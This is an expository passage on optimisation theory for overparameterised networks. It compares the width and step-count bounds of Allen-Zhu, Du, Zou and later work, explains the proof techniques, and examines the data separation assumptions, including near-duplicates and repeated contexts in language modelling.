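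*An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Zou and Gu, 2019) reduced the width required for gradient descent on the same kind of network to about n⁸L¹²d/δ⁴, and the number of steps to about (n²L²/δ) · log(1/ε). It used a tighter lower bound on the gradient and a sharper estimate of the distance travelled. For 1,000 samples, three hidden layers and δ = 0.1, with all constants set to 1, the factor multiplying log(1/ε) falls from 9 × 10²⁰ to 9 × 10⁷.

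### How the proof avoids exponential growth in depth

The proof of the two theorems has four steps, the first of which concerns the network at random initialisation. Multiplying a vector of length 1 by a hidden matrix gives a vector whose squared length is about 2, since each of its m coordinates has variance 2/m. ReLU then sets about half the coordinates to zero, which brings the squared length back to about 1. Each layer adds a random error of order 1/√m, but these errors partly cancel, so the total after L layers is about √(L/m).

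This works for any one fixed vector, but the proof needs a bound that holds for every vector, since training could change the weights in any direction. A hidden matrix followed by ReLU can stretch some vectors by a factor of about 2, and multiplying this worst case over L layers gives a bound of 2^L. This bound is far too loose, because a vector that one random matrix stretches the most is very unlikely to be mapped to one that the next matrix also stretches the most.

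To make this precise, Allen-Zhu and colleagues first consider vectors with only about m/L nonzero coordinates. The set of these vectors is small enough, in a suitable sense, for the probability bounds to hold for all of them at once, and the layers together stretch each one by at most a factor of 2. Any other vector is a sum of about L such vectors at right angles to one another, so the layers stretch it by at most a factor of order √L. For 100 layers, √L is 10 and 2^L is about 10³⁰.

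The first step also shows that different samples stay apart inside the network. Each layer multiplies the distance between two samples by at least about 1 − O(δ). Since δ is at most of order 1/L, the distance after L layers is at least a constant times δ.

The second step bounds how much the network can change inside the ball. In the two-layer proof, no single neuron's weights moved far. In a deep network, the ball limits each weight matrix only as a whole, so a few neurons' weights could move a long way. A neuron can switch only if its input started within some distance ξ of zero or changed by more than about ξ. A larger ξ increases the number of neurons in the first group and reduces the number in the second. Choosing ξ to balance the two shows that at most a fraction of order ω^(2/3)L of a layer's neurons switch.

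If few neurons switch in one layer, its output changes little, so few neurons switch in the next. The proof writes the change at a given layer as a sum of contributions from all the earlier layers and applies the √L bound to each. The errors then add up, whereas applying the argument one layer at a time would multiply the constants and bring back the exponential growth. With this method, no hidden layer's output changes by more than about L^(5/2)ω. As in the two-layer proof, these bounds hold for all nearby weights at once, including the trained ones.

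The third step proves the lower bound on the gradient. The gradient is a sum of contributions from the n samples, which could cancel. To show that they don't, the proof considers the sample with the largest loss. About a δ/n fraction of the neurons in the last hidden layer are near their switching point on this sample but not on any other. The proof splits the random weights into a large part and an independent small part. For a constant share of these neurons, the small part makes the neuron active or inactive on the chosen sample with equal probability, but doesn't change whether it is active on the other samples.

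The neuron's gradient therefore has two equally likely values, which differ by the chosen sample's contribution, so they can't both be small. Summing over about δm/n such neurons gives a squared gradient of order δm/(dn) times the largest loss on any sample. That loss is at least F/n, so the bound is δmF/(dn²). The second step shows that the gradient changes too little inside the ball to invalidate the bound. The argument uses only the last hidden matrix, because bounds for the earlier ones would need a much longer proof.

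The last step proves semi-smoothness by comparing two nearby points in the ball. For any two numbers a and b, φ(a) − φ(b) equals a − b times a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is 1 if both numbers are positive and 0 if both are negative, so it equals the derivative of φ at the first point unless the neuron switches. Few neurons switch, and their effect is the extra term in the inequality. In a wide network, training reaches weights that lie much nearer the start than the edge of the ball. The same estimates show that the network's outputs at these weights stay close to their linear approximation, so the theorem describes the near-initialisation regime.

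### Training that leaves the ball

Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that practical training often leaves the ball. To see whether their two properties still hold there, they trained VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and plotted the loss around six points on the training path, from epoch 5 to epoch 160 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Each plot covers two directions, the gradient and an estimate of the direction in which the loss curves downwards most sharply. At all six points, moving against the gradient reduced the loss enough that there was no need to search for downward curvature. They made similar plots for residual networks with 32 and 110 layers, for CIFAR-100 and for noisy labels.

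The plots suggest that the two properties extend beyond the ball, but they are weak evidence about the landscape as a whole. Each plot shows two directions out of millions, around a point that SGD had reached, so it can't reveal bad minima elsewhere.

Proofs of convergence outside the ball exist for much simpler problems. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) proves that gradient descent can train both layers of a two-neuron ReLU network to represent a linear function, even though the loss has many saddle points. With ordinary Gaussian initialisation, training fails with constant probability for two neurons, and this probability falls exponentially as neurons are added.

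### Wide networks still have bad local minima

Under the theorem's assumptions, no local minima block the path that SGD takes. A common summary of this work is broader, that wide networks have no bad local minima. *A Deep Learning Theory*, a Microsoft Research post for a wider audience, says that with overparameterisation "there won't be local minima blocking the SGD training". The post doesn't mention the ball around the initialisation, so a reader could easily take this as a claim about the whole landscape.

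That broader claim is false at every width. Suppose we replace the last hidden matrix of a randomly initialised network with one whose entries are all slightly negative. The previous layer's outputs are never negative, and with high probability at least one is positive for each sample. Every neuron in the last hidden layer is then inactive on every sample, and the network outputs zero for every input.

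A small enough change to the weights leaves all these neurons inactive, so the loss is constant nearby and the point is a local minimum. Its loss is half the sum of the squared labels, and adding more neurons of the same kind doesn't remove the minimum. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the minimum is about 2.8 from the random start in spectral norm, far outside the ball. The theorem holds because gradient descent from a random start never moves that far.

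### Other losses and architectures

Allen-Zhu and colleagues extend the result to other loss functions. For convex losses, the number of steps grows like 1/ε instead of log(1/ε). For some losses that are neither convex nor as well behaved as squared error, they guarantee only that the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's outputs becomes small, in a number of steps that grows like 1/ε². With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, gradient descent classifies every training sample correctly after about n⁶L²/δ² steps. This number doesn't depend on ε because the network only has to give each correct label a probability above one half.

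They also cover simple convolutional and residual networks, but describe only how the proof changes. The required width for convolutional networks is polynomial in n, L, 1/δ and the number of pixels.

The method came from their earlier proof for recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes a sequence, such as text, by applying the same weight matrix at every time step, so the proof can't rely on fresh randomness at each step, as a proof for a deep network can at each layer. Allen-Zhu and colleagues describe the later paper as a greatly simplified version, with a proof of 30 pages instead of 80.

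### A rival proof with exponential width

At almost the same time, Du and other co-authors extended the Gram-matrix argument to deep networks in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*. They train every layer with gradient descent on squared error and assume a smooth activation function such as log(1 + e^z), which resembles ReLU without the kink. Each layer contributes a Gram matrix, and the argument works if the smallest eigenvalue of any one of them stays above zero. They use the matrix for the last hidden layer. Below, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width version of that matrix.

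In a fully connected network, where every neuron receives input from all the neurons in the previous layer, their bounds allow an error in the first layer to grow by a constant factor at each later layer. The required width is therefore 2^(O(L)) times a polynomial in n, 1/λ and 1/ρ, where ρ is the failure probability, and the number of steps also grows exponentially with depth. In their residual network (ResNet), each layer after the first adds a small correction to its input:

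x_ℓ = x_(ℓ−1) + (c/(L√m)) · σ(W_ℓ · x_(ℓ−1)),

where σ is the activation function and c is a small constant. An error now grows by a factor of at most 1 + O(1/L) per layer. Over L layers this multiplies it by no more than a constant, just as (1 + 1/L)^L never exceeds 2.72. The width and the number of steps are then polynomial in n, L and 1/λ. Du's group took this as a demonstration of the advantage of residual connections, which in practice make very deep networks easier to train.

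Allen-Zhu and colleagues reply that this exponential advantage doesn't exist for ReLU, since their own bounds are polynomial in depth for both architectures. They also object that λ is the eigenvalue of a complicated matrix defined layer by layer. Du's group proved that λ is positive, but Allen-Zhu and colleagues say it is unclear whether 1/λ is even polynomial in n and L.

Du's group say that the different assumptions make a fair comparison impossible, but they stress their better dependence on the number of samples, n. The width they require grows as n⁴, while they attribute n³⁰ to Allen-Zhu and colleagues, whose current version has n²⁴. Du's group argue that dependence on n matters more in practice than dependence on depth, because a network such as VGG has only about 16 layers while ImageNet has around a million images. But their required width scales as n⁴/λ⁴, and λ can shrink as n grows,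 so the width may be much larger than n⁴.

The two papers conflict less on depth than their summaries suggest. Du's group write in a footnote that fully connected networks may not need width exponential in depth, and that ReLU with careful random initialisation might avoid this requirement. Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved that it does. The exponential factor is therefore a weakness of one method of proof, not evidence that plain deep networks need exponential width. Similar factors have been hard to remove from some related results. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* improves an earlier analysis of regression by replacing its exponential dependence on depth with a polynomial one.

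Zou and colleagues independently proved a polynomial bound for ReLU networks that sort inputs into two classes. Their proof also keeps the weights in a small region around their initial values. They calculate how long training can run before the weights might leave that region, then choose a width large enough for training to finish within that time. For gradient descent with cross-entropy, the width needed to classify every training sample correctly grows roughly as n²⁶L³⁸/δ⁸. Their separation assumption is weaker than in the other results, because only inputs with different labels have to be at least δ apart.

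## The assumption that no two samples coincide

The convergence theorems hold for any bounded labels, but only for inputs that meet certain conditions. Allen-Zhu and colleagues summarise their condition as requiring all samples to be distinct, which they call minimal because no network can give two identical inputs different outputs. The theorems need more precise conditions, and the size of their bounds depends on how close two inputs are to being identical.

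### Four versions of the condition

The weakest version of the assumption requires only that no two inputs are equal. The theorem for deep networks uses a numerical version, in which all inputs have length 1 and lie at least δ apart. Any finite set of distinct inputs is separated by some δ above zero, so for inputs of length 1 the two versions allow the same training sets. But the theorem's bounds on width and training time depend on δ.

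Du and colleagues state their two-layer result for datasets in which no two inputs are parallel, meaning that no input is a multiple of another. This rules out datasets that contain both x and −x, even though the two are distinct. The convergence proof itself uses a fourth condition, that the smallest eigenvalue λ₀ of the infinite-width Gram matrix H∞ is positive.

A separate theorem shows that λ₀ is positive if no two inputs are parallel. Each input xᵢ defines a function of a neuron's weight vector w, equal to xᵢ where the neuron is active and zero elsewhere. The entries of H∞ are the average inner products of pairs of these functions, so λ₀ is zero only if some linear combination of the functions, with coefficients that are not all zero, vanishes for almost every w. Each function jumps as w crosses the plane perpendicular to its input. If no two inputs are parallel, these planes are all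 different, so each has a point that lies on none of the others. Only one function jumps at that point, and the others can't cancel the jump, so its coefficient must be zero. The same argument applies to every input.

So if no two inputs are parallel, λ₀ is positive. If λ₀ is positive, the inputs are distinct, because two equal inputs would give H∞ two equal rows. Neither implication holds in reverse, as the examples with opposite inputs below show.

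Scaling inputs to length 1 can create duplicates. A photograph and a copy at half the brightness are different but parallel vectors, and dividing each by its own length makes them identical. Allen-Zhu and colleagues avoid this by dividing all inputs by the same number, so that none is longer than 1/√2. They then add one coordinate that brings each length to 1/√2, and another that always equals 1/√2. Every input now has length 1, distinct inputs stay distinct, and no two can be opposite because they share the same positive last coordinate. For inputs prepared this way, all four conditions allow the same training sets. The fixed coordinate has the same effect as giving each neuron a random bias, a constant added to its input.

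### Two inputs at an angle θ

The theorem about parallel inputs shows that λ₀ is positive but not how large it is. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle θ, the formula for H∞ from Arora and colleagues gives the answer exactly. The matrix has ½ on its diagonal and cos θ · (π − θ)/(2π) off it, so

λ₀ = ½ − |cos θ| · (π − θ)/(2π).

For small angles, λ₀ is about θ/(2π) and the distance between the inputs is about θ, so λ₀ shrinks in proportion to the distance. The last column of the table gives the width from the two-layer formula, n⁶/(λ₀⁴ρ³), with n = 2, a failure probability ρ of 0.1 and constants dropped.

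| Angle θ (radians) | Distance | λ₀ | Width from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| π (opposite inputs) | 2 | 0.5 | 1 million |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 6 million |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.018 | 6 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0016 | 9 × 10¹⁵ |

The proof requires these widths, but the task does not, since two neurons with output weights of opposite sign can fit any labels on two inputs that aren't parallel. The deep theorem is even more sensitive to distance. Dividing a small δ by ten multiplies the width it requires by 10⁸, compared with roughly 10⁴ for the two-layer formula.

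Training can also be slow for close inputs, depending on the labels. At θ = 0.01, the sum of the two errors decays at a rate of about 1 and their difference at a rate of 0.0016. Suppose the network's predictions start near zero. If both labels are 1, nearly all the error is in the sum, which falls by a factor of 100 in about 5 units of time. If the labels are 1 and −1, nearly all the error is in the difference, which takes about 2,800 units to fall by the same factor.

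Close inputs have a similar effect in deeper networks. Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, study the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures the similarity between inputs using the network's gradients at initialisation. For two inputs separated by a small angle θ and a network with L hidden layers, their formula gives the NTK matrix a smallest eigenvalue of about Lθ/(2π), once its diagonal entries are scaled to 1. Depth therefore makes close inputs easier to distinguish, but the eigenvalue is still proportional to the angle.

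### Identical inputs

At θ = 0 the two inputs coincide and every entry of H∞ is ½. Its eigenvalues are 1, for the sum of the two errors, and 0, for their difference. Training cannot change the difference between the errors, because the network always makes the same prediction for identical inputs.

If the labels are 0 and 1, the best common prediction is ½, which leaves a loss of ½ · (¼ + ¼) = ¼. A wider network or longer training can't reduce this loss. If the two labels are equal, the two errors are equal from the start. The error along the zero eigenvector, which training can't change, is then already zero, so the duplicate does no harm even though the training set violates all four conditions.

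The same reasoning covers any number of copies. If an input appears k times with labels yᵢ and average label ȳ, and the network predicts u, the sum of squared errors is

k(u − ȳ)² + Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)².

The second term doesn't depend on the weights, so gradient descent behaves as it would on a single sample with label ȳ, counted k times. Counting a sample more than once doesn't slow the decay in the two-layer proof. If λ₀ is calculated from the distinct inputs alone, a wide enough network reaches a global minimum even when samples coincide, though the loss there is above zero if identical inputs have different labels.

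This applies to full gradient descent. When two samples have the same input but different labels, no single set of parameters minimises the loss on every sample, so the noise in SGD's gradient doesn't vanish and SGD with a fixed step size keeps moving.

Zou and colleagues' theorem already allows for harmless duplicates, since it doesn't require inputs with the same label to be separated.

### Opposite inputs

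Two opposite inputs are parallel, so the theorem that requires no two inputs to be parallel doesn't apply to them. But their λ₀ is ½, the largest value possible. Each neuron is active on only one of the two inputs, unless its weight vector is exactly perpendicular to them, so training on one input leaves the prediction for the other unchanged.

Several opposite pairs together can cause a real failure. For any number z, max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, so in a two-layer network without biases

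f(x) − f(−x) = (1/√m) · Σᵣ aᵣ(wᵣ·x),

which is a linear function of x, whatever the weights. Take as inputs the six corners of a regular hexagon centred on the origin, each at distance 1 from it, and label them alternately +1 and −1. Opposite corners then have opposite labels, so the linear function would have to equal 2 at each of the three corners labelled +1. But these three corners add up to the zero vector, so the function's values there must add up to 0 rather than 6. No network of this form can fit the labels, however wide it is. The best it can do is to predict 0 everywhere.

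Neighbouring corners of this hexagon are a distance of 1 apart, so the inputs are well separated, but λ₀ is zero. λ₀ is also zero whenever inputs with d coordinates include more than d opposite pairs. The fixed coordinate that Allen-Zhu and colleagues add removes this problem because it makes opposite inputs perpendicular.

Other theorems treat opposite inputs differently. In *Towards moderate overparameterization*, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019) replace each input by the list of all products of two of its coordinates, and require these lists to be linearly independent. An input and its opposite have the same list, because the minus signs cancel, so a single opposite pair violates the condition. If inputs have d coordinates, any set of more than d(d + 1)/2 of them also violates it, however far apart they are. For ten coordinates, this limit is 55 inputs. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi note that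 products of more than two coordinates can also be used, which raises the limit.

### Lower and upper bounds for larger training sets

The two-input calculation also limits λ₀ for larger sets, because λ₀ can't exceed the smallest eigenvalue of the 2 by 2 block of H∞ for any pair of inputs. A single pair at an angle of 0.01 therefore keeps λ₀ at or below 0.0016, even if all the other inputs are far apart. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same fact to bound the smallest eigenvalue of a related kernel matrix by the distance between the closest pair.

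A lower bound is harder to prove, because many inputs can together produce a small eigenvalue even if no pair does. *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar, 2024) proves one for two-layer ReLU networks with both layers trained. Let s be the smallest distance from any input to another input or to another input's negative, so s is never more than δ. For inputs of length 1 with d ≥ 3 coordinates, a wide enough network has, with high probability, a smallest eigenvalue between s²/d³ and δ, ignoring constants and logarithms.

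Earlier lower bounds required the inputs to be random and their number of coordinates to grow with n. Karhadkar and colleagues need neither condition. They write the quantity to be bounded as the average size of a weighted sum of functions on the sphere, one for each input. Each function is zero outside the half of the sphere centred on its input. They use spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart of sine waves, to show that these functions can nearly cancel only when s is small.

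For inputs without near-opposites, s equals δ, and the two bounds differ by a factor of about d³/δ. In the two-input calculation, λ₀ is proportional to δ, which agrees with the upper bound. If λ₀ is close to the lower bound for some larger sets, the theorems require far more width for those sets. Substituting s²/d³ for λ₀ in the two-layer formula gives n⁶d¹²/s⁸, which has the same eighth power of separation as the deep theorem. This comparison is rough because the matrix that Karhadkar and colleagues study also includes the contribution of the output weights. Their lower bound for deeper networks whose layer widths never increase is weaker still, about s⁴/d³.

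*On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) derives a lower bound of this kind for inputs with an extra coordinate fixed at 1, which rules out opposite pairs. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) point out in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* that, when the number of coordinates is fixed, adding inputs reduces the smallest distance between any two of them and pushes the smallest eigenvalue towards zero.

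Newer theorems still rely on the condition. In *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) add random noise to training and allow the weights to leave the neighbourhood of their starting point. They still assume that a matrix built from the outputs of the first hidden layer has a positive smallest eigenvalue, and they call this assumption data separability.

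### Near-duplicates in real data

Du and colleagues say that most real datasets contain no parallel inputs, but give no measurements. Even if this is true, the bounds may be useless, because they depend on how close to parallel the inputs are. Image collections such as CIFAR-10 contain near-duplicates, for example two versions of the same photograph. Suppose the two versions differ by one brightness level, up or down at random, in each of their 3,072 pixel values. If the typical pixel value is about 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, the angle between the two is about 0.01, as in the last row of the table.

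When two samples nearly coincide, the guarantee becomes very weak, but training does not necessarily slow down. Marreddy and Liu trained a five-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The bound based on the smallest eigenvalue stayed nearly flat, while the actual loss fell quickly. They attribute the difference to the labels. Training is slowest to reduce the difference between the errors on two near-duplicates, but that difference is usually small to begin with because near-duplicates usually have the same label.

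Marreddy and Liu prove for two inputs that the squared component of the labels along the slowest eigenvector is proportional to the square of its eigenvalue, assuming that the difference between the labels is at most a constant times the distance between the inputs. In convolutional and fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, they found the same relation across most of the eigenvalues, and it persisted throughout training. They also derive a convergence bound that closely matches the observed loss curve. This bound is less general than the original theorems because it assumes a similar relation between the network's errors and the eigenvalues, which they observed in experiments.

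If labels are assigned at random from ten classes, two near-duplicates get different labels nine times out of ten, and the network must then learn to separate them. This is probably one reason networks fit random labels more slowly than true ones.

Close inputs may matter outside the near-initialisation regime too. In *Data Uniformity Improves Training Efficiency and More*, Wang and Gu (2025) analyse gradient descent for a broad class of networks that includes transformers, and prove that a smaller minimum distance between inputs can slow training. They also fine-tuned LLaMA-1 language models on examples chosen to be far apart. With 10,000 such examples, the 13-billion-weight model reached two preset loss levels sooner than with 10,000 random ones. On two question-answering benchmarks, it did better than with the random examples and about as well as with the full set of 20,000. These results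 support choosing varied data, but they are weaker evidence about minimum distance, because spreading examples out changes much more than the distance between the closest pair.

### Repeated contexts in text

In language modelling, identical inputs with different labels are normal. A language model reads a context, the sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) so far, and predicts the next token. *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) counts one context for each token in a document, beginning with the empty context before the first token. Any two different documents of the same length therefore share a context that is followed by different tokens, namely the sequence of tokens before the first position where they differ.

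Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, merges these duplicates. Each distinct context becomes one sample, and its label is the set of frequencies with which different tokens follow it. If token z follows a context with frequency p(z) and the model gives it probability q(z), the average cross-entropy loss on that context is

−Σ p(z) · log q(z) ≥ −Σ p(z) · log p(z).

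The right-hand side is the entropy of the observed frequencies, and the two sides are equal only if q = p. If a context occurs four times, followed three times by "mat" and once by "sofa", the lowest possible average loss is 0.56 (using natural logarithms), which requires the model to give them probabilities of 75% and 25%. The minimum loss is above zero, and a model that reaches it still can't predict every next token in its own training data.

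Thrampoulidis gives conditions under which a linear model that uses fixed numerical representations of the contexts can bring the loss arbitrarily close to this floor. The model gives each token a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. For tokens that follow a context, gradient descent makes the differences between scores match the logarithms of the frequency ratios, so "mat" ends up log 3, or about 1.1, above "sofa". Tokens that never follow the context need a probability of zero, which finite scores can only approach, so the loss gets closer to the floor without reaching it.

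For a whole corpus, the floor can be low. If the corpus has N different documents of T tokens each, and the model conditions on all earlier tokens in a document, the floor is log N per document, or log(N)/T per token, which the model reaches by assigning each document a probability of 1/N. For a million documents of 1,000 tokens, that is about 0.014 per token. Exact copies of documents lower the floor, because they repeat the same next tokens after the same contexts. If the context is limited to a short window of recent tokens, more contexts coincide and the floor is usually higher.

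A model may also be too small to reach the floor. *Next-token prediction capacity* shows that a model with k weights and a vocabulary of ω tokens can match arbitrary next-token frequencies for at most k/(ω − 1) contexts. With a billion weights and 50,000 tokens, this is about 20,000 contexts. Real text is easier to fit than arbitrary frequencies, because most long contexts occur only once, and for those the model only has to give one token a probability close to 1.

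## How many parameters the theorems require

"Overparameterised" refers to the number of parameters, but most of the bounds so far are on width. A theorem may bound the number of parameters needed for a zero-loss network to exist, the number needed for gradient descent to find one, the width of every hidden layer, or the width of a single layer. These numbers can differ by many orders of magnitude for the same training set.

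### Memorisation, trainability and width

Theorems that show only that some weights fit the data require the fewest parameters. Fitting one arbitrary number exactly for each of n training examples means satisfying n equations, so a network generally needs about n adjustable weights, or n times the number of outputs if it has several. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (Kawaguchi and Huang, 2019) proves a version of this, showing that any architecture with fewer weights can fit some datasets closely only if its weights are enormous.

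In *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022) prove that, for random inputs and a smooth activation function, networks with close to the minimum number of neurons can fit any labels as closely as desired. Two adjacent layers of √n neurons have n weights between them, one for each of n training examples. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, about 224 neurons per layer would give enough weights. The theorem requires networks larger than this by only a logarithmic factor.

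Classification can take fewer weights than matching prescribed outputs exactly, because the correct class only needs the highest score. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet with random labels, and it fitted 95% of them. Bombari and colleagues give its size as about 24 million weights. Matching 1,000 prescribed outputs on each of 1.28 million images would take more than a billion weights.

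The number of parameters in a layer depends on how many inputs it receives as well as its width. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a first hidden layer of width n = 50,000, the number of training images, has 154 million weights. A second layer of the same width would add 2.5 billion. If the wide layer instead follows a layer of 100 neurons, it has 5 million incoming weights.

### The bounds for CIFAR-10

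The two-layer theorem of Du and colleagues requires a width of n⁶/(λ₀⁴ρ³), up to an unknown constant factor. For n = 50,000 training examples, n⁶ is 1.6 × 10²⁸. Since λ₀ is at most ½, dividing by λ₀⁴ multiplies this by at least 16, giving at least 2.5 × 10²⁹ neurons. A failure probability ρ of 0.1 raises the width to at least 2.5 × 10³². For deep networks, the theorem of Allen-Zhu and colleagues has a factor of n²⁴, which is 6 × 10¹¹² for the same n, excluding the terms for depth and data separation.

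Zhang and colleagues trained a network with 512 hidden neurons that fitted nearly all the random labels on CIFAR-10, using about 24 weights per image. The two-layer bound requires a network about 5 × 10²⁶ times wider, even leaving out the bound's dependence on the failure probability. Kawaguchi and Huang trained an 18-layer residual network with 11,169,994 weights to 100% training accuracy on several datasets, including 50,000 images of pure noise with random labels.

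These were classification tasks and the bounds above are for squared error, but the gap is large for squared error too. Bombari and colleagues used Adam, a variant of gradient descent, to train four-layer ReLU networks to match random numbers on random inputs. The loss fell to zero once the number of weights was of the same order as the number of samples. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi report the same threshold for networks with one hidden layer.

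### How the bounds came down

Later proofs reduced the requirement. *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer* (Nguyen and Mondelli, 2020) showed that only the first hidden layer has to be wide, provided no later layer is wider than the one before it. *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Nguyen, 2021) proved a similar result for ReLU networks whose last hidden layer is the wide one. For networks with one hidden layer, *Improved Overparametrization Bounds for Global Convergence of SGD for Shallow Neural Networks* (Polaczyk and Cyranka, 2022) reduced the required width to n^1.25.

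Other bounds, for two-class problems, depend on a margin γ (defined below) instead of a power of n. Ji and Telgarsky (2019) proved one for a single hidden layer in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2019) extended it to deep networks in *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?*. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) improved its dependence on depth in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*.

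The table omits constants, logarithms, failure probabilities and the number of outputs. d is the number of input coordinates, b is the number of samples per SGD step, and k is the larger of d and the width of the other hidden layers. A "standard start" uses random weights of the usual size, and a "special start" rescales some of them to suit the proof.

| Result | Required size | Hidden layers | Activation | Inputs | Algorithm |
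|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, 2018 | width n⁶/λ₀⁴ | one | ReLU | no two parallel | gradient descent |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2018 | every layer n²⁴L¹²/δ⁸ | any number | ReLU | at least δ apart | gradient descent, SGD |
| Zou and Gu, 2019 | every layer n⁸L¹²/δ⁴; for SGD, n¹⁷L¹²/(b⁴δ⁸) | any number | ReLU | at least δ apart | gradient descent, SGD |
| Song and Yang, 2019 | width n⁴/λ₀⁴ | one | ReLU | λ₀ above zero | gradient descent |
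| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2019 | n² weights; for ReLU, n⁴/d² | one | smooth or ReLU | random, on a sphere | gradient descent |
| Kawaguchi and Huang, 2019 | n weights | two or more | smooth | distinct, length 1 | gradient descent, own step size for each weight |
| Nguyen and Mondelli, 2020 | first layer n (special start) or n² · 2^O(L) (standard start) | any number | smooth | almost any; random for the n² result | gradient descent |
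| Nguyen, 2021 | last hidden layer n (special start); otherwise n² for one hidden layer, n³k³ for more | any number | ReLU | almost any; random for n² and n³k³ | gradient descent |
| Bombari and colleagues, 2022 | n weights between the last two hidden layers (special start) | two or more | smooth | random | gradient descent |
| Polaczyk and Cyranka, 2022 | width n^1.25 | one | ReLU | random, on a sphere | SGD with small enough steps |
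| Ji and Telgarsky, 2019 | width 1/γ⁸ | one | ReLU | two classes, margin γ | gradient descent, SGD |
| Chen and colleagues, 2019 | every layer L²²/γ⁸ | any number | ReLU | two classes, margin γ for most samples | gradient descent, SGD |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | every layer L¹⁶/γ⁸ | any number | ReLU | two classes, margin γ | gradient descent |

Factors omitted when a bound is quoted can matter more than its exponents. Bombari and colleagues require more than n · log⁸n weights between the last two hidden layers. For CIFAR-10, log⁸n is about 190 million, so taken literally the condition requires about 3 million neurons per layer, compared with 224 without the logarithmic factor. Nguyen's bound for deep networks is often quoted as n³, which is about 10¹⁴ for CIFAR-10, but the omitted factor k³ raises it to at least 3.6 × 10²⁴.

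Song and Yang also give a bound that can be as low as n²/λ₀⁴. It replaces n⁴ with n²α(α + θ²), where α limits how far a single neuron's contribution to the Gram matrix can be from the average, and θ/√n is the largest dot product between two different inputs. If the inputs are nearly perpendicular and not too numerous, α and θ are small. In the worst case, α is n and θ is √n, so the bound is again of order n⁴. Raw photographs are closer to the worst case because their pixel values are never negative, which typically makes their dot products large.

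Each result that requires only about n parameters is limited in some way. Kawaguchi and Huang prove that some architecture of this size is trainable, not that every one is, and their definition allows each weight its own step size. The other results require a special initialisation. Bombari and colleagues multiply the variance of the output weights by d³n², or about 7 × 10¹⁹ for CIFAR-10, and pair up neurons so that the initial outputs cancel. With output weights this large, tiny changes to the hidden weights are enough to correct the predictions. Earlier proofs needed very wide networks to keep the changes this small.

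Among the results in the table for networks with one hidden layer, ReLU activation and standard initialisation, Polaczyk and Cyranka's has the lowest power of n, n^1.25, which comes to about 750,000 neurons for CIFAR-10. Their theorem doesn't give a maximum step size, so it gives no explicit bound on training time.

### Two ideas behind the smaller bounds

Nguyen also trains the output weights, which avoids the need to count the neurons that switch. Training these weights adds a second Gram matrix, G, and the proof only has to bound its smallest eigenvalue. G is built from the neurons' outputs, so it changes gradually as the weights move, even when neurons switch.

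For one hidden layer with standard initialisation, the smallest eigenvalue of G grows in proportion to the width m, which limits the distance the output weights travel to about n/√m. The proof requires this distance to stay below a constant, so m must be at least of order n².

This proof derives all the guaranteed progress from the output weights and treats the movement of the hidden layers only as an error to be controlled. The result is therefore close to the method of Livni and colleagues, which fixes n random hidden neurons and trains only the output layer. It shows that training the hidden layers as well does no harm, but gives little information about what that extra training achieves.

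The rank of the matrix G is at most the number of neurons in the last hidden layer, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero when that layer has fewer than n neurons. Bombari and colleagues allow fewer neurons by using the weights between the last two hidden layers. The gradient for each of these weights is the output of the neuron below multiplied by the sensitivity of the network's output to the neuron above. Two layers of m neurons therefore give m² products for each sample, and n samples can have linearly independent gradients once m² reaches n. With 224 neurons per layer, an image has 224 outputs in the last hidden layer but 50,176 such products.

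Having enough products doesn't guarantee independence, so most of the proof is spent showing that, for random inputs, the n lists of products are far from linearly dependent. The proof subtracts the averages that the lists have in common and applies bounds from random matrix theory to what remains.

### What a margin assumption buys

The margin-based bounds depend on n only through logarithms. Ji and Telgarsky consider labels y of +1 or −1 and the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), which is small when the output f(x) has the correct sign and a large absolute value. They assume that one coordinated movement of the hidden weights pushes every training output towards its correct side. More precisely, each possible starting weight vector w has a direction v(w) of length at most 1, such that for every sample i

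yᵢ · E[v(w)·xᵢ · 1[w·xᵢ > 0]] ≥ γ,

where E is the average over random w. The margin γ is at most ½, because only half the neurons are active on any input. It is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel, so every training set covered by the theorem of Du and colleagues has a margin, though it may be tiny.

Moving the weights a distance r in this way increases each y·f(x) by about rγ. The logistic loss falls exponentially as y·f(x) grows, so it reaches ε once rγ is about log(1/ε) plus the size of the largest initial output. With high probability, none of the n initial outputs exceeds a constant times √(log n) in size, so r barely depends on n. With squared error, the predictions must match n exact values, and the distance the weights travel generally grows with n.

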